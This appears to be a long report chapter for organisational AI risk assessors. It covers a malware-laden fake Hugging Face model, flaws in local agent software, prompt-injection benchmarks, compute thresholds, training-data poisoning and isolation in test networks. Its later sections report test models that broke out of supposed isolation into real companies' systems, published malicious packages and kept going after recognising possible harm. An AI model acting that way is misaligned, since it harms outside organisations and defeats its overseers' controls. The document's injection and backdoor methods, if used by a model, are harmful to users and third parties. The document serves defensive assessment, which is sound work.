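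In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). On 7 May researchers at HiddenLayer, an AI security company, identified a fake version on Hugging Face. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attackers copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but added an instruction to run a script. On Windows computers, the script fetched a program that stole saved passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets and sent them to the attackers. The attack failed on Mac and Linux computers.

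Many developers use popularity as a proxy for whether a download is safe, so the repository's popularity might have reassured a cautious user. In under 18 hours it reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated these figures. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that fit one of two auto-generated patterns, such as a first name, a last name and three digits.

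Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also found six related repositories that another account had uploaded on 24 April, some of them under the names of well-known models. This was a real attack, not a researcher demonstration, but HiddenLayer does not identify any victims, and the inflated download count can't be used to work out how many there were.

Testing the model's answers would not have revealed the attack, because the malicious code was in a script stored beside the model. Scanning the repository might also have missed the password-stealing program, because the script downloaded it from elsewhere. Martinez (2026), in *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter on Hugging Face*, recommends a setting that stops a repository's own code from running when a user loads a model. That is a sensible default, but it can't stop users from running the script themselves,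 and HiddenLayer found that the instructions told them to do so.

### Agent software on the user's own computer

People also call an agent "local" when it runs on the user's own computer, even if the model it uses does not. Such an agent can send every prompt to a vendor's model elsewhere while it opens files, runs commands and uses stored passwords on the user's computer.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, examined the code of one such program, OpenClaw, the platform behind the agent that deleted a Meta employee's emails. They collected all 602 security advisories (public notices of a flaw) that the project published between 31 January and 15 May 2026, nearly six a day. They recovered the faulty code for 446 of these. The advisories list 12 of these flaws as critical, 134 as high, 250 as medium and 50 as low severity. In the largest group, of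 77, the software failed to check properly whether someone was allowed to do what they asked. Other common flaws let an outsider run commands or reach files beyond the permitted folder.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether automatic code scanners could find such flaws. They wrote new rules for two scanners, using only the 229 advisories from before April, and tried them on the 217 later ones. The scanners detected 21.7% and 13.8% of the later flaws with their standard rules, and 66.8% and 75.1% with the new rules. The count was generous because it included a warning anywhere in a file that the developers later corrected.

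The new rules also produced many false alarms. When the researchers ran them on OpenClaw's code from June and checked 50 of the warnings, only six pointed to code that matched the flaw in question. A clean result from a standard scanner is therefore weak evidence that an agent is secure, and the improved scanners still need a skilled person to interpret their results.

The 602 advisories show how quickly an installed copy of OpenClaw can become outdated. Someone who installed it in March and never updated it could have been missing fixes for many of the 217 later flaws by mid-May. The advisories don't show that OpenClaw is less secure than its rivals, because Zhang and colleagues didn't test any other agent.

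These flaws were in the software around the model, so a better model would not have prevented them. Every part of the agent runs with the user's full privileges, so a mistake in one part can expose everything the user can reach. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model's refusal is useless if the program that reads it discards it.

Some local agents are also reachable from the internet. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research that found tens of thousands of exposed agents with flaws that could let an outsider run commands on the computer. This can happen when an owner wants to control the agent from a phone and sets it to accept connections from any address. Strangers can then send it instructions too, even though it still runs on the owner's computer.

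### How well open models resist hijacking

In its 2025 evaluation, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. One risk it tested was agent hijacking, in which a prompt injection makes an agent carry out an attacker's task. Agents built on the most secure of the DeepSeek models were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

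That result is now out of date, and CAISI's main comparison was between countries. The four American models included OpenAI's gpt-oss, which also has open weights, so the result was not a clean comparison of open and closed models. CAISI's announcement quoted the US Commerce Secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

A newer open model, the Chinese GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did much better in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI gave each model a simulated workspace with attacks hidden in the email, calendar and documents. For each model and task, it chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks. None of the 31 hijacked GLM-5.2. When CAISI then used an automated system that kept adjusting its attacks, GLM-5.2 appeared to hold out longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones.

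CAISI tested the closed models with their vendors' additional safeguards on and the open models without any. Customers would get these setups by default, so this is a fair way to compare two deployments. But it can't separate the effect of the models from the effect of the vendors' filters. A company that runs GLM-5.2 can add its own filters, and the results don't show how well the model would do with them.

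PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests models on longer office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor took the tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional assignments, and added attacks based on ones its own researchers had discovered. A model fails a test if the attacker achieves a goal such as stealing data or installing ransomware.

Attacks succeeded in 2.4% of tests on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, all closed models. They succeeded in 31.4% of tests on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 39.0% on GLM-5.2. The error ranges for these two were about seven percentage points either way, so it is uncertain which is more vulnerable, but both were clearly more vulnerable than the best closed models.

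GLM-5.2 had an attack success rate of 0% in CAISI's test of public attacks and 39.0% in PromptArmor's test. The two tests used different attacks and different tasks, and buyers could reach very different conclusions depending on which figure they saw. The higher figure is more useful for judging what a determined attacker might do, though it doesn't predict how often anyone will attack a particular company.

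PromptArmor sells AI security services and advertises how often its attacks succeed, so it has a commercial interest in high success rates. This is a better reason to doubt the overall rates than the ranking of models, because a company that sells to users of every model gains little by favouring one. Still, a buyer should look for similar rankings from evaluators who don't sell security. CAISI's tests with adaptive attacks support PromptArmor's ranking.

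### When "closed" becomes the reassuring feature

Closed weights don't prove that a model is safe. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* expresses a general worry that the tests above support for the strongest models. But attacks also succeeded in 33.3% of PromptArmor's tests on GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed OpenAI model, about the same as for Kimi K3. The worst result, 91.4%, was for Grok 4.5 from the American company xAI, so an assessor can't rely on a model's country of origin either.

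CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. They hijacked every model at least once. The models differed sharply in how often they were hijacked, and more capable models were not always more resistant. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, likewise found that repeated attacks succeed against closed models.

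The attacks on Copilot, Gemini Enterprise and Claude described earlier all involved closed models. Keeping the weights secret didn't prevent these attacks, because the attackers only had to place text where the assistant would read it.

Customers of closed models often get their protection from the service around the model. VentureBeat reported that an attacker who adapted to the defences hijacked an Anthropic browser agent in 31.5% of attempts before the company's safeguards were applied. A vendor can add filters, watch for attacks across many customers and fix a flaw on its own servers, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. A company that runs its own model has to do these jobs itself or go without them.

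### The dispute over releasing weights

Supporters of open weights argue that the models can be as safe as closed ones. Ubicloud, a cloud company with a commercial interest in open models, found that they match leading closed models on standard safety benchmarks. Ubicloud gives a model no credit when the provider blocks a harmful prompt before it reaches the model, whereas CAISI tested closed models with such protections switched on. Ubicloud's method is better for comparing the models alone, but a buyer who won't be adding any protection learns more from CAISI's.

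Critics emphasise that nobody can recall weights once they are public. The UK's AI Security Institute warned that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder. An attacker can also practise on a downloaded copy without any vendor noticing.

The House Homeland Security Committee cites a real case of misuse. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. Public reports said the attacker had used a Chinese open-source security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

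This is a serious argument about whether developers should release such models, but a company choosing an assistant faces a different decision. If an architecture firm declines to download a DeepSeek model, criminals will still have their copies, so the firm has to ask what could go wrong in its own use of the model.

The House report does raise some concerns for companies in that position. It compares Chinese models to the cheap Huawei and ZTE network equipment that American carriers later had to replace, and warns that removing the models could take years and cost billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). It also notes that some newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. A company could keep running the version it has, but might have to pay for the next one or do without.

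The two committee chairs want American developers to produce models that companies can download and adapt, so they don't oppose open weights in general. They object mainly to who makes today's best open models, which is a separate concern from whether the weights are available. They also relied partly on classified briefings, which outsiders can't check.

### Checks before running a model in-house

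If the architecture firm considers replacing its hosted assistant with an open-weight model on its own server, it should first check where the model files come from. It should find the developer's Hugging Face account through the developer's own website, because search results and trending lists can lead to a fake account. If someone has adapted the model, the firm needs to know who adapted it and which model they started from.

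Some file formats for model weights, such as Python's "pickle", can run code when a user opens the file, whereas the safetensors format stores only the numbers and a description of how they are arranged. The firm should read any scripts in the repository before running them, and load the model for the first time on a spare computer with no network connection. Martinez also recommends recording the exact version the firm has checked, so that a later download can't bring in different files without anyone noticing.

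Next, the firm should find out who can connect to the server. An employee can try to open the server's address on a phone using mobile data instead of the office network. If a login page appears, a stranger could also reach it and try to get past it. A firm that rents the server from a cloud company also has to ask that company the same questions about retention and access that it would ask any other vendor.

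The firm then has to list the safeguards its old vendor supplied and decide which to replace. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), a study of attacks on open-weight models, recommends several layers of protection. Ofonagoro writes in *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) that models on secure local infrastructure still need testing, access controls and oversight.

Moving the model in-house does not by itself close any of the 30 routes by which an outsider could steal a contract, because the assistant still reads the same mail and has the same ways to send data out. It does let the firm control the server's connections, which it couldn't do when the assistant ran at Microsoft or another vendor. If the firm also keeps its documents in-house and blocks these servers from contacting outside websites, an outsider can no longer get data out through web search, saved documents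 or running code, or send instructions in through web pages. The limits suggested earlier would close the 12 remaining routes, which use links, images and replies. With outside websites blocked, however, the assistant can't look anything up online.

Finally, the firm should name someone to apply patches and someone to cover when that person is away. The model, the program that runs it and the agent software may each come from a different developer, with updates announced separately. The firm should install security fixes to the software quickly, but test a new version of the model before using it because its answers may change. If nobody at the firm has time for this work, a hosted assistant with limited access to the firm's files is probably safer, even though prompts are sent outside the firm.

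## Small models and training compute

A company that runs its own model often picks a small one because it needs a less powerful computer and costs less per answer. Some assessors also take the small size as a sign of low risk. Regulators do something similar when they set stricter rules for models above a certain amount of training compute, but they use that threshold to select which models need closer scrutiny. An assessor who approves a deployment because its model is small is judging the risk by size alone.

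### Why size came to stand for danger

Models have tended to become more capable as developers trained them with more compute. Researchers describe this pattern with scaling laws, which relate training compute to how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Better prediction usually brings better performance on other tasks, including dangerous ones such as breaking into computers. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler add in *Training Compute Thresholds* that people use capable models more widely and rely on them more heavily, so a failure does more harm.

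A common estimate of training compute is

C = 6ND

where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (a token is a word or part of one). For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. That makes six.

Take a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, which are roughly the figures for Meta's Llama 3 8B:

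C = 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Training this model would therefore occupy about 3,800 such chips for a week, or longer in practice, because chips rarely reach their rated speed. Even so, the total is only about 1/14 of the 10^25 threshold in the EU's AI Act and about 1/140 of California's threshold of 10^26.

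"Small" can be ambiguous because some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion per token, and the smaller number belongs in the formula for training compute. Assessors could reasonably call this model either large or small.

### What crossing a threshold triggers

The lower of the EU's two training-compute thresholds is 10^23 FLOP. A model above it that can generate text, audio, images or video generally counts as a general-purpose AI model, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The 8-billion-parameter model used about seven times that much compute, so its developer has documentation and transparency duties.

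The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most capable and poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model against attackers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists one other route to this classification, in which the Commission designates a model that used less compute. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, although developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that it counts as on the market before August 2025.

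California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report before releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of its risk assessments.

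All these duties fall on the company that develops the model, and neither law treats a model below the compute threshold as safe to connect to a payroll system. A buyer of a smaller model may have less information about it, because the laws require its developer to do less testing.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

Heim and Koessler defend compute as the best initial filter available. A developer can calculate it cheaply and estimate it before training begins. Outsiders, such as the cloud company that supplies the chips, can check the figure. Evading a threshold is difficult because using less compute usually produces a weaker model. Using more compute also costs more, so a threshold spares most small companies. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the alternative, testing every new model for dangerous capabilities, would cost startups far more, and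 that most of the models tested would pose no such danger.

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that the link between compute and risk is weak and changing. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises the case. Doctors can use low birth weight as a warning sign because good evidence connects it directly to harm, whereas compute is linked to harm only indirectly, since it has to predict capability and capability has to predict risk. Better data or a better design can raise capability without more compute, and risk also depends on where people use the model and what safety training it has had.

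Cohere gives the example of Llama 3 8B, which outperforms the much larger Falcon 180B. Falcon's developers trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, so by the formula above it took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about five times as much as Llama 3 8B. Cohere also warns that developers might design their models to stay just under a fixed compute threshold. As a developer, Cohere has an interest in avoiding such rules, but that doesn't affect the Falcon comparison.

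The comparison is stronger evidence against a fixed threshold than against compute as a measure. Falcon 180B came out in 2023 and Llama 3 in 2024, by which time developers had learned to get more from the same compute. Transformer points out that the most advanced language models at any given time have consistently been those that used the most compute. A regulator can still use a threshold to find those models, if someone keeps it up to date.

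Updating the threshold is hard, partly because there are good reasons to move it in either direction. More efficient training makes smaller models more dangerous, which is a reason to lower it. But compute for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so a threshold that once covered only the leading models soon covers many others, which is a reason to raise it. According to Bertuzzi (2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*), France and Germany pushed for a higher EU threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. By April 2026, observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, and the Commission had not committed to changing it (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

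An assessor doesn't have to settle this dispute. The Frontier Model Forum and a 2025 survey of experts by Oxford researchers both reject compute as the sole test of risk, and Heim and Koessler agree that some low-compute models could be dangerous.

### How capability rises without the count

There are several ways a system can become much more capable while the training compute of its underlying model stays almost the same.

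In distillation, a large "teacher" model writes examples and a small "student" model learns from them. Suppose a teacher with 400 billion parameters writes 10 billion tokens. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so this adds 8 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 1% of the compute used to train the 8-billion-parameter student. The AI Act's preamble suggests including the compute for synthetic data in the student's total. But the teacher's own training doesn't count towards that total, though it could have taken 50 times as much compute as the student's.

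**Fine-tuning.** Further training on selected examples usually adds about 1% to the original compute. The highest share Heim and Koessler knew of for a typical model in 2024 was about 14%. (Developers have since put much more compute into this stage.) Yet improvements after the main training run can raise capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. At the top of that range, the 8-billion-parameter model would perform like one trained with 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold.

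If a company starts from a model that someone else trained, its own records show only the compute it added, which may be tiny.

A model can do better if it runs for longer, either by working on a problem for an hour instead of a minute or by trying it repeatedly. If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, 20 attempts have about a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^20). Repeated attempts help most when the system can recognise a correct answer, for example because a program runs without crashing. Transformer suggests that regulators could also count the compute used to run a model, but nobody can know that amount when the model is released.

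The company that deploys a model often decides how to fine-tune it and how long to let it run. It can also add tools, which Cohere lists among the ways to improve a finished model. An assessor who looked up the training compute in January would find the same number in June, even if the company had since fine-tuned the model on its own files and let it run overnight with a web browser.

### Small models with wide access

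Suppose the architecture firm uses two systems. A very large model with no tools and no access to the firm's files polishes the wording of brochures. An 8-billion-parameter model sorts everyone's email and can open attachments, forward messages and delete them. The large model might put a false claim in a brochure, which an editor could catch, but the small one could forward a client's contract to a stranger or delete a year of correspondence. Forwarding or deleting email takes very little intelligence, so the model's small size does almost nothing to prevent this.

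A model with the right access has to do little to be useful in an attack. In July 2025 CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, reported a malicious program called LameHug, which attackers had emailed to government officials. LameHug sent written task descriptions to the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, Alibaba's open-weight model, hosted on Hugging Face, and ran the commands the model wrote. These commands collected details about the computer and copied documents for the attackers. CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to a Russian state hacking group.

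Alibaba trained that model on about 23.5 trillion tokens, including those used to train the earlier model it started from. By the 6ND estimate, that is about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU threshold. LameHug did its damage by running commands on an official's computer. A competent programmer could have written the same commands into the program beforehand, so LameHug is weak evidence that such models make attackers more skilled.

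Size also gives little protection against tampering during training. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a study of poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a model's training data. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. About 250 planted documents were enough at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

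The 250 documents made up only about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would have made large models much harder to poison. The study doesn't show whether 250 documents would be enough to poison much larger models, or to cause behaviour more harmful than gibberish. But within the range it covers, an assessor has no reason to trust a model more because of its size.

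### Small models and software flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software that the company restricted access to it. AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding such flaws, then tested whether much cheaper models could do the same analysis. It gave the models the faulty section of code for two of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised, one in each of the operating systems FreeBSD and OpenBSD.

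Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight models found the FreeBSD flaw, including gpt-oss-20b, which uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. The OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only gpt-oss-120b explained it fully. Qwen3 32B correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical but rated the OpenBSD code as secure. Size was therefore a poor guide to which model would succeed.

The main objection is that AISLE told the models where to look. A real search starts with millions of lines of code, and the OpenBSD prompt also hinted at the kind of mistake to look for. The models also raised many false alarms, and a model that calls everything dangerous will find every flaw without saving much work. After a reader's comment, AISLE gave six of the models the corrected FreeBSD code, and only gpt-oss-120b recognised it as safe in all three runs.

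Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested the objection by giving five models the whole files instead. In 80 attempts, none fully explained either flaw, though some identified the right part of the code. Semgrep also sells code-scanning tools. The five models it tested were all large or leading ones, so the results show how much the hints helped, but not how small models compare with large ones.

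AISLE responded by building a simple program that guides a cheap model through every file. The model first writes notes on what the file does, then looks for flaws, then reviews its findings several times. With this program, gpt-oss-20b found the FreeBSD flaw in two of three runs on the whole file, and raised no false alarm about it in three runs on the corrected version (Fort, *System Over Model*).

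AISLE then used the smallest model in OpenAI's range to scan the core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files, without telling it where to look. Hundreds of findings survived the automated review. Staff checked the 30 to 40 most promising with coding assistants and found several real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one of them. All the experiments together cost less than $100 in model fees. *Finding zero days with any model* (APNIC, 2026) reports new flaws found with both commercial and open-weight models, and also credits the software around the model.

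A large model still has advantages. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a review by a penetration tester, notes that AISLE didn't report rediscovering the OpenBSD flaw with its scanner and never tested whether the models could build a working attack. In a separate benchmark of that skill, Mythos took full control of the target for 16 to 18 of 41 flaws, while GPT-5.5 did so for one or two. An assessor can reasonably expect a small model to be worse at complex attacks, but shouldn't assume that it can't find a simple flaw in the company's own software, especially if it has good tools and plenty of time.

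### Resistance to prompt injection

Several teams, mostly in 2026, have measured whether larger models are better at ignoring planted instructions. The results are mixed, so an assessor cannot rely on size even to choose between models.

Comparing models from the same family is the fairest way to isolate the effect of size, because their training is more alike. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models tasks such as fixing software and organising files, and planted instructions in the material the models had to read. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) measured how often planted text diverted a model from a simple task, and *RIPA* (2026) tested models that control robots. The public contest mentioned in the previous section also included several models from one family, and its full results are in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian,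 Lin and colleagues, 2026). The table gives attack success rates, so lower is better.

| Test | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B: 29.9% | Llama 3.1 8B: 22.0% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Gemma 3 12B: 18.7% | Gemma 3 27B: 13.8% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Qwen2.5 14B: 20.9% | Qwen2.5 32B: 25.7% |
| *Readable Before Actionable* | Qwen2.5 7B: 47.0% | Qwen2.5 14B, compressed: 42.5% |
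| *RIPA*, direct order to ignore earlier instructions | Llama 3 8B: 0% | Llama 3.3 70B: 100% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5: 1.3% | Claude Opus 4.5: 0.5% |

The larger model did better in four of the six comparisons. In the most striking exception, Llama 3 8B resisted only the bluntest attack, and two other ways of presenting the instructions to it worked every time, so the result is less reassuring for small models than it looks. Rates from different tests aren't comparable because each team used its own attacks.

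Size matters less when the models come from different families. In the contest, attackers did slightly worse against models that scored higher on a difficult science test, but the correlation was weak and could be due to chance (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, yet attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that how a developer trains a model matters more than the model's general capability.

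*Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025), an earlier test of 34 models, found no significant security advantage for larger versions when the models answered without reasoning first. With reasoning, larger versions did modestly better. Reasoning made most models more secure, but the very smallest ones less secure.

A more capable model can also be more likely to carry out an attacker's instructions. Nguyen and colleagues found that attacks succeeded in 26.3% of tests on GPT-5, but only 8.4% on the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5 often carried out a planted instruction as if it were a necessary step in the user's task, and it completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs. A user who got the expected result would have little reason to suspect an attack. Low capability did not protect Llama 3.2 3B, which completed only 17.5% of its tasks when it wasn't under attack. Attacks on it still succeeded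 29.9% of the time.

Two other tests give more reason to worry about small models. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) collected instructions that people had planted on public web pages, and asked 13 models to summarise a sample of those pages. Small models followed the planted instructions in 4.2% of runs, large open-weight models in 1.2%, and medium-sized and closed models in 0.6% each. Small models also warned about the instructions least often, in 4.8% of runs, compared with 25.1% for closed models.

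Page format made a large difference. When the researchers removed a page's layout codes and supplied only its plain text, small models followed the instructions 8.0% of the time. The codes often show that a passage is invisible to human readers, which can help a model recognise it as suspicious. But keeping the codes also made the input longer, which caused some models to fail before they produced a usable summary.

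In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), attacks succeeded 84% to 90% of the time against three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, compared with 55.8% against GPT-4o and 10.7% against Claude Sonnet 5. These models also differ in age, developer and training, so the test can't show how much of the gap comes from size. The results are still useful to a buyer considering one of these models.

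The evidence therefore justifies extra caution about very small models, but it doesn't support ranking all models by size. The software around the model may matter as much. Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 attacks that had succeeded in their own simple agent program, using the same models in two commercial programs, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 22.4% worked again. Some of that drop may be due to chance, because an attack that succeeds once can fail when repeated even in the same program, but assessors can't assume that a model's result in one program holds in another.

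### Making good use of a small model

If the architecture firm switched its assistant to an 8-billion-parameter model and changed nothing else, all 30 routes for stealing a contract would remain. The smaller model might also be easier to hijack. The firm should ask for test results on the exact model it plans to use, including any fine-tuning, and find out which tools the model will have and how long it can run without a person checking.

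A small model makes sense for a narrow job, and a narrow job is easier to make safe. The firm could have the 8-billion-parameter model only choose one of five folders for each incoming email. A separate program would reject any answer that isn't one of the five folder names, and would file the email. The most harm a planted email could then do is put a message in the wrong folder. That could still matter if the message contained a bid deadline, so someone should check the folders every day.

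## Isolated, internal-only and human-approved systems

The email sorter with five folders is fairly safe because of the program around the model, not the model's small size. Companies rely on three broader arrangements of this kind: running a system on a network with no outbound connections, keeping it for internal use, or having a person approve what it does. Each can prevent serious harm whatever model is inside. But an assessor usually learns about these arrangements from a diagram, a contract or a settings page, and in 2026 several leading AI companies discovered that the running system didn't match its description.

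### Isolation

Before releasing a model, developers often test how well it can break into computers. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag", from another machine. Since the model is told to attack, the developer normally wants a closed network where all the targets are invented.

Anthropic ran some of its cybersecurity evaluations with the testing company Irregular. Claude was told in the prompts that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither noticed for months, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

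They found out because of events elsewhere. In July 2026, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes, OpenAI models undergoing internal security tests with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems and some of Hugging Face's. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Six runs, which made up three incidents, had broken into the real systems of three organisations:

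- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It obtained login details and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, whose login details the model used to go further.
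- In one run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 systems and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

These organisations were real victims, so this is the strongest grade of evidence. The two that Anthropic had reached by the time it published had not detected the intrusions either.

The isolation existed only in the prompt, and the model could still reach the internet. Anthropic lists several checks that could have revealed this, including testing every path to the internet beforehand, monitoring the logs during the runs, and reading the transcripts more thoroughly. Testing the paths would have been enough. Telling the model that it was offline may have made matters worse by giving it a reason to treat real companies as fictional. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to phrase such limits as instructions ("You should not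 access the internet") instead of descriptions.

A test network with only fictional scenarios can still put outside systems at risk if an agent that is trying to break into something can reach them. Anthropic also remarks that such a network "may appear to be low-risk", because nothing inside it is real. The fictional content does limit what anyone could steal from the network.

A week after Anthropic's disclosure, Meta said that one of its models had also hacked another company during a test. Irregular described the cause as the "exact same evaluation-environment issue", according to Pardesi, Sultan and Dey of Reuters. Irregular would not say whether other clients were affected, according to Martin's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026). Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that Irregular has since cut off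 internet access for all the models it tests. When several companies use one supplier, a single mistake can remove the isolation at all of them, so one customer's confidence in the supplier gives the others little independent assurance.

#### Was the network or the model at fault?

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that runs the model in a test.) On this view, the models followed the exercise's instructions but had been misinformed about where they were. Axios made a similar correction to *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, stating that the models had not "escaped". Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, also blames faulty test environments that years-old security standards could have prevented.

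Anthropic revised its view in September, when *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) conceded that the company had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. Researchers had since rerun Mythos 5 from points partway through its transcript, which they edited to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it continued in most reruns. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness as well as to the open connection.

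The September account is better supported because it rests on experiments, not only on the models' own explanations. The network is still just as important. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed. An assessor can test a connection in minutes, whereas nobody yet has a reliable way to show that a model will behave well when it finds an open connection. But OpenAI's models got past existing controls, so a highly capable agent needs more than one barrier.

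The September assessment also raised the total to four incidents and seven runs. The first review had missed a set of transcripts from runs that turned out to have internet access. In one of these runs, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had also broken into real systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside security testing, and found no other case as serious.

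### Internal-only use

There are sensible reasons to think an unreleased model has little exposure. Criminals and other outsiders can't use it, no customer relies on its answers, and the developer can switch it off without disrupting anyone's business. Many formal checks apply only at release, such as the report that California requires from developers of the largest models, which makes the period before release look less dangerous.

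The 2026 incidents contradict the last step of that reasoning. Anthropic was running the kind of tests it carries out before release, and it never intended one of the models for general release. The model mainly responsible for OpenAI's incident was also for internal use only. Keeping a model unreleased limits who can use it without limiting which systems it can access. The organisations that these models broke into did not use them and had no say in the tests.

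An internal system can also have fewer protections than the public one. Anthropic and OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. Anthropic later checked its protections against the transcripts and found that the filters on its public model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents disclosed in July. The internal version was therefore riskier than the public one, at least for this harm.

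Anthropic had been monitoring its employees' coding agents, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the monitoring missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of the evaluation transcripts, after the fact. "Internal" use could therefore include work done outside the company.

The number of runs matters too. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. In 100 runs of the same mixture of tests, the chance of seeing even one such break-in would have been about 0.4%. A pilot can therefore finish without a break-in and provide almost no evidence about the risk of a system that will run day and night, even if the public never uses it.

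In another set of tests, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents access to the open internet and turned off some safety filters, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reported that an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. This rate of harmful behaviour is far higher than Anthropic's, but the two aren't comparable because the tasks and the access were different. AISI's connection was set up as intended, but the plan allowed too much, so checking that the network matched the plan would not have helped.

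Most internal systems are very different from these. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. A research model hacking a company doesn't make an assistant that books meeting rooms dangerous. Internal use does keep strangers from typing prompts directly and reduces the number of people who might act on a wrong answer. But although only staff use the architecture firm's assistant, the 30 routes for stealing a contract are still open because each begins with text from an outsider.

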